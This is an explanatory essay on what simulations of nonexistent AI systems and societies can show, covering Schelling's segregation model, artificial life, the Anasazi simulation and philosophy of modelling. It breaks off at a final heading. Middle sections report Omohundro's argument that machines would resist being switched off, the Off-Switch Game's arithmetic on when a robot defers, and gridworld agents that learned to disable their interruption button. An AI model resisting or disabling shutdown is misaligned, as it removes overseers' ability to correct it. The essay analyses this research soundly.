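# Simulating AI systems and societies that do not yet exist

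## What does it mean to simulate something that does not exist?

A simulation is a model that a computer or a group of people runs step by step to see what follows from its starting conditions and rules. Engineers simulate bridges before building them, and epidemiologists simulate outbreaks that may never happen. Researchers, companies and governments now use simulations to study how future AI systems might behave and how a society with many such systems might develop. Some write equations. Others run programs made up of simple rule-following agents or chatbots that talk to each other, ask a group of officials to respond to an invented crisis, or put a current AI system in a staged situation and watch what it does.

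Someone who simulates a society of AI systems that nobody has built may not be able to check the results against reality for years, if ever, whereas a weather forecaster can check a simulation the next day. The simulation's value therefore depends on what it represents and how strong a claim its makers draw from it.

### Models, targets and runs

A model is something that one builds and studies to learn about something else, called the target. Weisberg (2016), in *Modeling*, calls this "surrogate reasoning" and splits it into two steps. Someone first constructs a model and specifies what it represents, then analyses the model in place of the target. The target is always a simplified version of reality. A modeller who studies a city, for example, may include where people live and leave out the plumbing. A model also needs an interpretation, because the same exponential curve can describe a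 growing population or a nuclear chain reaction.

A run is one pass through a simulation from start to finish. A parameter is a quantity that the modeller sets before a run and can change between runs, such as the number of agents. Many simulations involve chance, which a computer imitates with a formula that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The same program normally gives the same run unless the seed is changed. The programming lesson *Schelling's Segregation Model* fixes the seed at 10 so that its run can be reproduced. Any one run may be a fluke, so modellers do several. The Complexity of Cooperation Web Site's *Exercise 1. Schelling's tipping model* has students do ten to get some idea of how much the results vary.

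An agent-based model simulates many separate agents that follow their own rules and interact. It is called an artificial society when the agents also have resources and the modeller studies the population as a whole. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind today's chatbots) chooses the actions. The program usually also has a memory and a set of tools.

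### Schelling's checkerboard

The best-known agent-based model needs no computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Schelling (1971) used a sheet of paper and two kinds of counter to study how neighbourhoods divide by colour. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traces an earlier checkerboard model of social interaction to Sakoda's 1949 dissertation, which hardly anyone now remembers.

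Six X agents and six O agents occupy a board of sixteen squares, leaving four vacant. An agent's neighbours are the agents on the squares that touch its own, including diagonally. An agent counts as content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. A discontented agent moves to the nearest vacant square where it would be content, measured in horizontal and vertical steps, and if several are equally near, it takes the first in reading order. The agents that are discontented at the start take their turns in reading order, followed by any that become discontented along the way.

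```
     Start          After four moves          End
   a b c d              a b c d             a b c d
1  X O X .           1  X . X O          1  X X . O
2  O X . O           2  . X O O          2  . X O O
3  X . O X           3  X X O .          3  X X O .
4  . O X O           4  X O . O          4  X . O O
```

At the start, eight of the twelve agents pass. The O at b1 does not, because only one of its four neighbours is an O. It moves to d1, where it has one neighbour of each kind. This leaves the O at a2 with no like neighbours. That agent cannot use b1, where all three neighbours would be X's, so it moves to c2, where three of six are O's. The X at d3 now has four O's and one X as neighbours, so it moves to b3. The X at c4 has one like neighbour out of four, so it moves to a4.

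After these four moves, two agents are no longer content. The X at c1 and the O at b4 now each have one like neighbour out of four, so the X moves to b1 and the O to c4. Every agent then passes, and the run ends with the X's on the left of the board and the O's on the right.

At the start, 16 of the 46 neighbours counted across all agents were of the same kind as the agent, or about 35 per cent. By the end, 32 of 44 were, or 73 per cent, and half the agents had no neighbour of the other kind. The rule required only a third, and it could have been satisfied without separation. If the four rows were XXOO, OOXX, empty and XXOO from top to bottom, all twelve agents would be content with only 42 per cent of neighbours alike, but the moves did not lead to that arrangement.

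An example with sixteen squares and one hand-picked start proves little about larger boards. Schelling's board had 13 rows, 16 columns and 138 agents, and in his main example each agent required half its neighbours to be like itself. The average share of like neighbours rose from 53 to about 83 per cent for one kind of agent and from 46 to about 80 per cent for the other. A different order of moves on the same board gave roughly 90 per cent. The order changed the details of the final map a good deal, but not its general character very much. When the agents required only about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, Schelling found the separation slight, with fewer than three like neighbours for every two unlike.

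The agents in this world do not object to segregation, since one that asks for a third of its neighbours to be like itself is equally content when all of them are. Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, instead gave every agent a preference for a neighbourhood split half and half, and showed, mostly by mathematical proof, that segregation still emerges and persists. Writers on the subject call a pattern like this emergent, meaning that it is present in the whole but absent from every part.

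### Three kinds of target

Schelling's board models something that exists, American cities, and anyone who thinks it describes Philadelphia can compare it with data from the city's census tracts. A simulation of the orders that present-day shopping agents place on a website also has a real target. The site's owner has the actual orders, and if the simulated ones look nothing like them, the simulation is wrong.

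Other targets could exist but may never be built, such as a town in which copies of one AI system hold every public office. A modeller can still ask whether the town's institutions would remain stable. Philosophers and scientists are used to modelling such targets, and Weisberg goes further, listing useful models of targets "known not to exist", such as perpetual motion machines. When a target does not exist, the modeller can check the reasoning and the plausibility of the assumptions, but has no outcome to compare them with.

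Some simulations are of things that people expect to exist, such as the successor to a present AI model that its developer is already planning, or a labour market in which AI agents do most of the programming. Work on future AI usually deals with targets of this kind. Predecessors and trends offer some indirect evidence about them, and it should eventually be possible to compare the simulation with the real thing. But whether a target counts as expected depends on people's opinions. If one researcher expects a system within three years and another thinks only that it could exist, they will interpret the same simulation differently.

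### Substitutes for people, or the thing itself

Artificial agents do two different jobs in these simulations. One is to stand in for the people being studied, as in Schelling's model, where a counter represents a household. Much of the recent work with language models has the same aim. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), which presents a social simulator built on language models, criticizes earlier simulators because their agents ran on simple functions that could hardly capture human thinking. Language-model agents are meant to be better substitutes for people.

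The other use of artificial agents is to represent AI systems. If companies are going to let AI systems bargain with each other, someone may want to know how those systems bargain, regardless of whether people would bargain the same way.

The distinction matters because it changes how a researcher should interpret the same result. Suppose language-model agents share a resource far more generously than human volunteers do. This is a defect to correct if the researcher wants substitutes for people, but a finding if the researcher is studying AI systems.

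Some papers move from studying agents as a society of their own to using them as stand-ins for people. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) puts language-model agents into a variant of Schelling's model and studies how they behave as a society. For future work, it proposes parallel experiments with human participants, to see which model's reasoning most resembles theirs, and a "digital twin" of a city on which policymakers could test measures against segregation. The digital twin would require evidence that the agents choose homes as people do, which results about the agents' own society cannot provide.

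### The kinds of simulation

The most compact kind of simulation is a set of equations. The modeller writes down how a few overall quantities (research spending, computing power, the capability of AI systems) affect one another, and a computer calculates how they change over small steps of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* points out that this method only approximates the solution to continuous equations, and the modeller hopes that the approximation is close enough.

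Agent-based models specify how individuals behave and produce the aggregate results from their interactions. Rennard (2006), in *Artificiality in Social Sciences*, calls this "bottom-up" modelling and traces it partly to artificial life, the study of lifelike systems made in software. It suits cases like the checkerboard, where the interesting behaviour comes from the interactions and can't be seen by studying the parts separately.

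In role-play, people make the decisions. Participants in a tabletop exercise play governments, companies or AI systems in an invented situation, and a referee usually works out the consequences of each move. The designers don't have to write rules for how a minister reacts to bad news, but they can't rerun the same player from the same starting point to see how the decisions vary, as they could with a computer simulation.

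Language-model societies replace the written rules, or the human players, with language-model agents. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), a language model takes over only one step of Schelling's program, counting similar neighbours, while the test for contentment and the rule for moving stay the same. At the other extreme, researchers write almost no rules of conduct and let the agents talk, remember and plan.

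In a staged test, researchers put a current AI system in an arranged situation, such as a fictional office where it has a chance to deceive its employer, and treat it as a stand-in for a later system. Biologists reason similarly when they study fruit flies or mice to learn about humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* records the standing worry that the stand-in and the target may work by different mechanisms.

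### What a run can support

The weakest claim that a simulation run might support is that an outcome is possible. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), Schelling's model shows that preferences alone could segregate a city, but gives no reason to think that they did. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model "extremely beautiful" but says it has nothing to do with how segregation in America actually arose. Schelling set aside organised exclusion and sorting by income, and was careful not to claim that they mattered less than preferences.

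Showing that an outcome is merely possible can still be useful. It means we can't infer from a city's segregation that its residents are strongly prejudiced. It also corrects our intuitions: when Weisberg put a version of the problem to friends, almost none of them guessed the answer. But a simulation shows that an outcome is possible in the real world only if its assumptions could hold there. It is easy to accept that households could move when they feel outnumbered, but with an AI system nobody has seen, people may disagree about whether the assumptions could hold at all.

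A conditional claim, that a result follows if certain assumptions hold, is stronger. For the sixteen-square board, it is as certain as arithmetic, and any reader can check it with twelve coins. The difficulty is that the assumptions include many details of the rules. Weisberg reports that on a 51-by-51 board, agents who demand that 30 per cent of their neighbours be like them usually end up with 70 per cent, clearly more separation than Schelling got from a demand for about a third. Unlike Schelling's agents, Weisberg's move to the nearest empty square whether or not it suits them, which may explain the difference. Weisberg considers the general result robust across many such changes, but *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It compares 54 sets of rules modelled on those in the literature and finds that they fall into three classes, with zero,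 one or two abrupt switches in the large-scale pattern. Studies often don't mention such small differences in the rules.

The strongest claim is that an outcome has a certain probability. Here a large number of runs can mislead. If 90 out of 100 seeds end in a divided board, that is a frequency inside the model, an estimate of how likely the outcome O is given the assumptions A. The probability of O in the world is

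P(O) = P(O | A) × P(A) + P(O | not A) × P(not A)

and the runs speak only to the first factor. Suppose the assumptions have a one-in-ten chance of holding. Then the 90 per cent contributes 9 percentage points, and everything else depends on what happens if they fail, about which the simulation is silent. The true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent, and running another million seeds would not narrow it.

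## Is a simulated world an experiment or a thought experiment?

Like experimenters, people who run simulations often set up conditions, change one thing at a time, repeat the run and call the output data. But a run only works out the consequences of assumptions that someone wrote down, which makes it seem more like a thought experiment. The difference matters for work on future AI because an experiment can reveal something about the world that nobody had assumed, while a thought experiment seems to draw its answer from what the thinker already believes.

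According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate moved back and forth between two camps for most of 25 years, and some philosophers now compare simulations to scientific instruments instead. The boldest claim for simulation as experiment came from biologists and computer scientists who set out in the late 1980s to create life inside a computer.

### Life as it could be

The computer scientist Christopher Langton, who organised the first conference on artificial life in 1987, wanted to extend biology from life as we know it to "life as it could be". The best-known attempt is Tierra, a program by the biologist Tom Ray, which Bedau (1998) describes in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*. Tierra's inhabitants are short programs that copy themselves, live in the computer's memory and compete for processor time. Ray wrote only the first of them, the ancestor, and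 its descendants soon filled the memory. Programs die, and copying sometimes introduces errors, so the population evolves. Fitter programs appeared, then parasites that exploited other programs, then hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites.

Ray thought Tierra was evolution in another medium, not a picture of evolution. In his view, digital life uses processor time to organise memory just as organic life uses energy to organise matter. If he was right, biologists had gained a badly needed second example of evolution. All the life they can study probably comes from one history, so they can't tell which of its features any life would have and which are accidents of what happened on Earth. Several writers hoped that programs like Tierra would supply more data sets to compare with the one we have.

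In *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, Silverman and Bullock object that the word "artificial" has two meanings. Artificial light is real light from a lamp, whereas artificial lime flavouring is a different substance made to resemble lime, even if it tastes exactly the same. We can put lamplight and sunlight in one category because physics explains what light is. But we have no agreed theory of what life is, so we can't say whether Tierra's parasites are a new example of life or a good imitation, and only a new example would be evidence about life in general.

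Their example of what can go wrong comes from American football. An underdog had won a Super Bowl, and the writer John Casti wondered whether it had just been lucky. He had a computer game play the same match many times, found that the underdog won more often than it lost, and concluded that luck wasn't the explanation. But the programmers may have adjusted the game after seeing the real result. Even if they finished it earlier, they had seen other results and formed opinions about the teams, so Casti may have measured only those opinions.

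Ordinary experiments also depend on theory. Neuroscientists disrupt a small area of a healthy brain with magnetic pulses and treat the effect as a temporary injury, although they can't be sure that it matches a real one. Others record from slices of rat brain, which no longer receive signals from the rest of the brain. Silverman and Bullock accept this, but point out that both procedures start with an actual brain and alter it. Someone who builds an artificial world starts with a blank computer, and everything lifelike about the result comes from the programming.

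Silverman and Bullock see one way out, which is to argue that the right sort of computation is itself life. Langton had made a similar suggestion, describing living things as systems in which the dynamics of information have taken control of the dynamics of energy. Silverman and Bullock do not endorse the idea. They say that such a theory need not be correct, and that researchers in artificial life would decide whether it was compelling enough. This seems too generous, because agreement among the people who build the programs would not make the parasites alive.

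Simulations of AI are partly in a better position, because an AI system is already a program. A learning program placed in an invented world can therefore be a real AI system, and no theory of life is needed to establish that. However, the world around it is usually an imitation, and the program is a real example only of the systems that exist today. To learn about a later system from it, one still has to argue that the two are of the same kind.

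### Replaying the tape of life

Bedau makes a more modest claim for artificial life, calling its simulations thought experiments. They leave out the details of real organisms, and researchers use them to find out what would happen if certain simple premises held. He calls them "emergent" thought experiments because nobody can work out the answer without running the simulation.

Craig Reynolds's simulated birds, the Boids, show why. Each bird keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and steers towards the centre of the nearby group. There is no rule about flocks. When the birds meet a column, the flock splits in two and rejoins on the other side, which hardly anyone would predict from reading the rules.

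Bedau's main case is a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined rewinding the history of life to an early point and letting it run again. Gould was confident that any replay would take a radically different course, because so much depended on accidents. He concluded that no law explained the apparent progress from single cells to animals with large brains. Bedau replies that Gould had no good grounds for predicting the outcome. Each replay might have different accidents and creatures, yet in nearly all of them the most complex creatures might still become more complex over time. Finding out would require building a computer model of open-ended evolution and running it repeatedly. When Bedau wrote, nobody had done this, because nobody knew how to make a program evolve in the open-ended way that life on Earth has.

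Bedau makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that natural selection can explain the human mind, language and morality. Dennett never built a model in which selection produced any of them, so in Bedau's view he was guessing. Both men had trusted their intuition about a system too complicated for intuition to be reliable. We easily believe that something is possible because we can picture it happening, or impossible because we can't.

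But suppose someone did build the model and complexity rose in 950 out of 1,000 runs. Gould could reasonably object that the programmers had built the trend in without noticing, as with the football game, and that the runs are therefore not evidence about the history of the Earth. The runs would still damage his argument, because he inferred from the importance of accidents that there could be no general trend, and the simulated world would have both. The simulation would then serve as a thought experiment, which can show that an inference is invalid without establishing what actually happened.

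### Why the result needs explaining

In an ordinary thought experiment, the person who reaches the conclusion usually sees why it follows, whereas someone running a simulation may get the conclusion without the reason. In *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) therefore describe simulations as thought experiments whose consequences follow from the premises, but not obviously. Such a result can't explain anything until someone has worked out why the simulation produced it.

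They propose doing this in three stages. The modeller first explores the simulation, deciding what to measure and noting any patterns. The modeller then forms hypotheses about what causes the patterns inside the simulation, and tests them by changing the program and running it again. Finally, the modeller relates the explanation to the theory about nature that prompted the work.

In the sixteen-square version of Schelling's checkerboard, the share of like neighbours rose from 35 to 73 per cent. One hypothesis is that moves unsettle other agents. The X at c1, for example, was content until two O's moved in beside it. To test this, we can let only the four agents that were discontented at the start move, and then stop. The share at that point is 28 out of 48, or 58 per cent. The remaining rise to 73 per cent came from two agents that had been content until others moved. So the rise had two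 causes, the initial discontent and the discontent created by other agents' moves, though the final map alone doesn't show this. A modeller who wanted to apply the result to a city would have to ask whether both causes operate there.

Six moves are easy to follow, but if the computer printed every step of a million moves, the reader would still not know why the pattern formed. Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* calls a method opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Simulations made of language-model agents are harder to explain than the checkerboard, where the rule for moving takes one sentence and only its combined effects are hard to foresee. Nobody can write down the rule by which a language model chooses its next remark, so the behaviour of each agent needs explaining as well as the behaviour of the crowd.

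Simplicity is therefore useful for more than saving computer time. *Understanding social science simulations* makes a related distinction between social simulations that resemble thought experiments and those that resemble experiments, and suggests that the thought-experiment kind gives more understanding because it can give well-founded answers about what would have happened if things had been different.

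### Could simulation replace the thought experiment?

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, argue that philosophers should use simulations for many of the purposes that thought experiments now serve. They list six: drawing out moral intuitions, justifying claims about what would have happened, exploring how ideas are logically related, showing what is possible, identifying causes, and following how a system changes over time. They think simulations can sometimes do better than thought experiments at all of these except drawing out moral intuitions, since a simulation can't show whether, for example, abortion is wrong.

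Their argument depends on what people can imagine accurately. When Galileo asked his readers to picture a ball rolling on a frictionless surface, they could rely on a lifetime of watching things roll, and the laws of motion are the same everywhere. Kant asked his readers to picture a society in which everyone breaks promises whenever it is convenient, and concluded that promising would disappear. Nobody has lived in that society, which contains many people with their own beliefs and interests. Anyone programming a simulation of it would have to decide who hears about a broken promise, how long people remember it, and what counts as convenient. Kant mentions none of these details, but his conclusion may depend on them.

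To show how badly intuition can fail, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman describe a model by Elliott Wagner that resembles a meeting between humans and aliens who want to deceive them. If the aliens have two signals, no meaningful language develops, as most people would guess. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman expected a third signal to make no difference, but with one particular way of learning and one pattern of deception, it produces mathematical chaos. The aliens succeed for a while, the humans catch on, and then things change again, at moments nobody could predict without perfect knowledge of the current state.

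In *Computational Modeling* (2012), Chandrasekharan, Nersessian and Subramanian expect computer models largely to replace thought experiments in science, because the systems that scientists now study have too many interacting parts to work through mentally. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman instead recommend using both methods, partly because the two go wrong in different ways.

Galileo's argument about falling stones is a good reason to distinguish simulations from thought experiments. On the older view, heavy things fall faster than light ones. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. El Skaf and Stuart, in *Scientific Models and Thought Experiments*, note that thought experiments often end in an apparent contradiction like this, whereas a model of the same fall can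 give speeds. A programmer who wrote the old rule into a simulation would have to decide whether two tied stones count as one object or two. The simulation would run without errors either way, and the contradiction Galileo relied on would never appear. El Skaf and Stuart also report a view that fits this example, that the two methods can sometimes serve the same purpose but support their conclusions in different ways.

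Mayo-Wilson and Zollman deny that opacity is special to simulations, which weakens it as another reason for keeping thought experiments. A table of laboratory measurements also needs explaining, and people often can't say why an imagined action strikes them as wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ban simulation from philosophy, but it doesn't remove the problem that Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock raised. A chemist who gets a result she can't explain has still learned something about chemicals, because chemicals produced it, whereas a modeller in the same position has learned something about his program. Beisbart also denies that simulations are experiments, using what he calls the over-control argument, and suggests that they can model possible experiments instead.

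For most simulated worlds, it is reasonably clear that a run is an experiment on the program and a thought experiment about everything else. The exception is a program that is itself an example of what the researcher wants to study, which is often the case when the subject is AI.

### An argument in prose

One well-known argument about AI exists in all the forms this debate is about. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argues that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself. The machine chooses whatever best serves its goal, and it will usually achieve less if someone switches it off. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch the coffee and can't do so once it's switched off. If the machine understands this and can prevent people from switching it off, it will tend to do so, unless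 something else in its goals outweighs the loss.

The argument makes explicit why a machine would resist being switched off. The machine needs no survival instinct or fear of death, and its goal can be harmless. The argument works as a thought experiment should, because the reader can see why the conclusion follows. But it assumes that the machine has a definite goal, knows about the switch, and gives no weight to the possibility that the person reaching for it has a good reason. The written argument doesn't show how much any of these assumptions matters.

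### The same argument as a game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell examined the last of those assumptions in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their game, a robot wants what a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. The human knows whether the action is good.

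Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. To compare the choices, multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-20) = -2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is the robot's best option because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because that best achieves its objective, which is also why the machine in the prose argument disables the switch.

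Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 - *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. The value of deferring becomes

0.6 × (1 - *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (-20) = 6 - 14*e*

which reaches zero when *e* is 6/14, or about 43 per cent. Deferring to a human who errs more often than that is worse than switching off.

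With these numbers, the robot still doesn't resist. Acting without permission is worth -2, so a robot with a hopeless supervisor switches itself off. The robot resists only if the action has a positive expected value before it consults the human. If the probability of +10 is 0.8 and that of -20 is 0.2, acting at once is worth 4 and deferring is worth 8 - 12*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. The robot then acts without asking once the human errs more than a third of the time. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, deferring is worth 10 × (1 - *e*), so even a very small chance of error makes it act alone.

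The kind of error matters too. In the original 60-40 case, if the human sometimes stops a good action but never allows a bad one, deferring is worth 6 × (1 - *e*). This is never below zero, so even a very cautious supervisor is worth consulting. If the human only errs by allowing bad actions, deferring is worth 6 - 8*e*, which stays positive until the error rate reaches 75 per cent.

None of this required a simulation. Playing the game a million times on a computer would only produce averages close to the ones above. The game is simple, but it makes explicit a point missing from the prose, that a machine's willingness to be switched off can depend on its own uncertainty and on how far it trusts the human. It makes the generous assumptions that the robot already wants what the human wants, has the right probabilities, and plays only once. It also doesn't explain how anyone would build such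 a robot.

### The same argument as a small world

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built tiny worlds for testing learning programs, including one with an off switch. An agent moves from square to square towards a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. It has to cross a square where, half the time, the simulation holds it until the episode ends. A button elsewhere turns this interruption off. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the button and walk straight through.

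The designers tried two learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to press the button, because doing so earns more points. Leaving aside the cost of the steps, pressing the button first earns 50 points, while walking straight through earns 25 on average because the agent reaches the goal only half the time. The designers scored the agents separately on whether they had behaved as intended, but the agents never saw that score, so they weren't trained to improve it.

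Unlike the game, this small world makes the learning explicit. The agents learned to disable the switch by trying actions and repeating those that earned rewards, not by following a rule Leike and colleagues had written or by reasoning from a description of the situation. In this respect the test was a genuine experiment on two learning programs, either of which could have failed to find the button. But the designers had chosen the rewards and put the button within reach. The agents also had no idea that anyone was switching them off, and the interruption was no different to them from a patch of glue on the floor. The machine in the prose argument understands what the switch is for, which is why researchers have since tested language models in comparable situations.

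The game predicts that the agents in the small world would disable the switch, as they did, even though the robot in the game left it alone. The interruption came at random, half the time, whether or not the agent was doing anything wrong, so it was like a human with an error rate of 50 per cent. The agents were also certain about what was wanted, because only the points counted for them. With a guaranteed gain of 50 and an error rate of one half, deferring in the game is worth 25 and going ahead is worth 50.

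## What can a model show when there is nothing to compare it with?

The off-switch game and the gridworld give results that agree, but nobody can yet compare either with the advanced machine they are meant to model. People who model past societies usually do have some record to check against, though philosophers disagree about what a good match proves. A much-discussed case is a simulation of a valley in Arizona whose inhabitants left about 700 years ago.

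### The Artificial Anasazi

Ancestral Puebloan farmers, often called the Anasazi, grew maize in Long House Valley for centuries. Their numbers rose and fell, then dropped sharply, and by about 1300 the valley was empty. Diamond (2002), in *Life with the artificial Anasazi*, explains that archaeologists estimate the population by counting the house sites in use at a given time and assuming five people per house.

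A team of archaeologists and modellers tried to reproduce this history from the year 800 onwards, publishing one version of their model in 1999 and another in 2002. They first used evidence about past weather, groundwater and soil to estimate how much maize each of five kinds of farmland could have produced each year. They then added simulated households, which choose where to live and farm using very limited information. A household moves when its harvest is too small, and a new household forms when someone marries. The team took the households' lifespans, food needs and storage capacities from studies of later Pueblo groups and other subsistence farmers.

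In the 1999 version, the households were fairly similar. The population rose and fell at roughly the right times but was much too large, and when the modellers changed the households' characteristics to shrink the population, the settlement collapsed too early. In 2002 they let households differ in when they had children, split up and died, and let harvests vary from plot to plot. They measured the gap between the simulated and recorded number of households in each period, added up the gaps, and looked for the settings that made the total smallest.

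The best run follows the record fairly well, including the steep decline, but it has too many households early on, and some remain after 1300. Diamond calls the complete abandonment the main discrepancy, because in the model the valley could still have supported people then. The modellers concluded that the environment alone may not have driven everyone out and that something else must have pushed or pulled the last families away.

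The team chose the settings using the same record they then compared the model with, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been. The mismatch around 1300 is more informative because it remained even after they had adjusted the model to fit.

### Does the match explain the history?

Joshua Epstein, one of the modellers, has the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence" for this kind of work. The team claimed their model went a long way towards explaining the valley's history, but Grüne-Yanoff argues in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* that it did not.

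Grüne-Yanoff compares the valley simulation with a simulated car crash. Engineers divide the car into small cells, measure the material in each one, and use the laws of motion to calculate how the force of the impact travels through them. We have good evidence for both the laws and the measurements, so the simulation explains why the windscreen broke. In the valley simulation, the households' rules take the place of the laws of motion, and Grüne-Yanoff thinks we have little evidence for those rules. Reproducing the record doesn't confirm them, because countless other rules would reproduce it about as well. The modellers got similar results when they replaced the households with individuals of different ages.

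Nobody can observe the Ancestral Puebloans, and they left no written account of how they made decisions. Living farmers are an uncertain guide, because small farming societies differ widely in how much they share and cooperate. Experiments would not settle the matter either, because the model applies the same rules to settlers in an empty valley, a crowded population short of good land, a community in slow decline, and one that is collapsing. Researchers would have to test people in all these situations to confirm the rules, and they would learn what they wanted to know from those tests, without the simulation.

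One reply is that this standard would rule out causal explanation in most of social science. Historians and economists rarely know every step that led to an event, and their data are often poor. On this view, an explanation can be partial, but it has to identify the things that produced the outcome and show what they do. For example, someone might explain a financial crisis by pointing to reckless mortgage lending. The simulation would then be a partial explanation of the settlement's history, and its failure to empty the valley would show that part of the explanation is missing.

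I think the reply is right about the standard, but that standard works only if the parts of the model produce the match. Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and found that its success depends on two settings that adjust the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households the land could feed. Assuming that the population always equals the carrying capacity, without simulating the households' behaviour, fits the record almost as well. So the model is some evidence that the supply of maize limited the population, but very little evidence about how families decided where to live.

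### A target that nobody can observe

If no house sites had survived, the modellers would not have known that their first population was too large, or had any reason to suspect that something besides poor harvests had emptied the valley. Anyone who simulates a society that does not exist also has no record to check the model against.

Tan (2022) points out in *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling* that a model of something merely possible can be wrong, because the thing may not be possible at all. The Lotka-Volterra model, a standard pair of equations for predators and prey, allows the number of animals to be a fraction. Taken literally, it describes an ecosystem containing fractions of a fox, which could not exist. Likewise, some models of natural selection assume an infinite population. So we need some way to tell which models describe real possibilities.

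Tan's surrogacy challenge is that the usual way is not available. A model stands in for its target, so we normally judge it by comparing the two. With a merely possible target, there is nothing to compare, and Tan finds the alternatives inadequate:

- **Running a simulation of the model.** If the simulation has the same made-up assumptions, it can't show that they describe a possible system.
- **Relying on established theory.** This can help when the model comes from well-confirmed laws, but Schelling simply stipulated the rules of his checkerboard.
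- **Asking whether the model is credible, as a realistic novel is.** A story can be coherent and still describe something impossible. Tan repeats an example from the philosopher Ylwa Sjölin Wirling, Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, in which some people see the future.

Even where theory or credibility gives us some evidence, Tan says, we still aren't comparing the model with its target.

In his reliability challenge, he grants that such models are often right and asks what would explain their success. Models of the atom improved because physicists kept correcting them in response to what they observed. If nobody can correct a model this way, it seems to be right only by coincidence, and we have no good reason to trust it. Philosophers of mathematics face a similar problem in explaining how our beliefs about numbers could be reliable when numbers have no effect on us.

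Tan accepts that some models avoid this challenge because they are built to follow known laws of nature. For example, a manufacturer can simulate a crash in a car that nobody has built, because the laws of motion will apply to it and engineers can measure the steel in advance. A society of future AI systems is harder to simulate because we don't have well-confirmed rules for how its members will behave.

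Tan considers two solutions. The first is that these models show only what is conceivable or mathematically consistent. This makes them easier to defend but less useful, since a consistent set of equations may describe nothing that could physically exist. The second, which he prefers, is that the models are about actual things after all.

*Representing Non-actual Targets?* (Verreault-Julien, 2022) defends this second view by separating what a model depicts from its target, which is what people use the model to reason about. *Animal Farm* depicts talking pigs, but one of its targets is communism under Soviet rule. Similarly, physicists describe an imaginary machine with a ratchet that would run forever on the random motion of molecules in order to understand why no actual machine can. British patent examiners reject designs for perpetual motion machines on the same grounds.

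This account of the ratchet is convincing, but it is less useful for understanding future AI, because what we learn from a simulated society about present AI systems or institutions may not hold for later ones.

### Two meanings of "possible"

A how-possibly claim says that certain conditions could produce an outcome, but "could" has two meanings. An outcome is possible for all we know if our evidence doesn't rule it out. It is objectively possible if the world really could be that way. For all we know, a feud drove the last families from Long House Valley. If archaeologists proved there was no feud, that explanation would no longer be possible for all we know, but a feud would still have been objectively possible.

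A modeller who calls an outcome possible may mean that nothing we know rules it out, or that it could actually happen. The difference matters because the less we know, the less we can rule out. If someone simulates an AI system taking over a government and no evidence contradicts the assumptions, that may only be because we have little evidence. The claim that such a takeover could actually happen needs positive support, such as a demonstration that each necessary ability can exist.

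Grüne-Yanoff would ask how many other possibilities there are. Investigators who have narrowed the possible causes of a fire to three are close to an explanation, which they would not be with a list of thousands. Changing the Anasazi model's settings and rules can produce a huge number of possible histories that fit about equally well. Grüne-Yanoff regards this abundance as an embarrassment and considers most such histories little better than just-so stories.

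He thinks simulations can do better by showing what functions the parts of a system might perform, without claiming to identify the causes. His example is an early simulation of the atmosphere, built from six equations expressing accepted laws of physics. It reproduced the patterns of wind and pressure for about four simulated weeks and then broke down into chaos. The modellers stabilised it by assuming the air never loses kinetic energy, although they knew friction turns some of it into heat. Because the assumption is false, the simulation can't be a possible causal history of the weather. But it showed that the original model lacked something to dampen its instabilities, a function that one or many causes might perform in the real atmosphere.

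Grüne-Yanoff judges such an analysis by whether its parts are simpler than the behaviour they explain, whether they differ in kind from it, and how much depends on their organisation. The Anasazi households do well on these criteria because a few simple rules produce a complicated history. He points out that the modellers could have emptied the valley by adding a rule that every departing family draws others after it, but this would explain little because the rule is too similar to the abandonment itself. Since the modellers added no rule that emptied the valley, he denies at one point that the model offers even a potential explanation, although his conclusion is more generous.

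Verreault-Julien would ask instead what real thing the model helps us reason about. If the claim is that an explanation is possible for all we know, the target is the real event that needs explaining. A claim about what the world allows has the world as its target, and the scenario in the model need not be possible, as with the ratchet. The two approaches are compatible, and a simulation of future AI should be able to satisfy both. Its makers should be able to say what they want us to conclude about the actual world, and why this scenario deserves more attention than the thousands of others they could have programmed.

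### What such a model can still do

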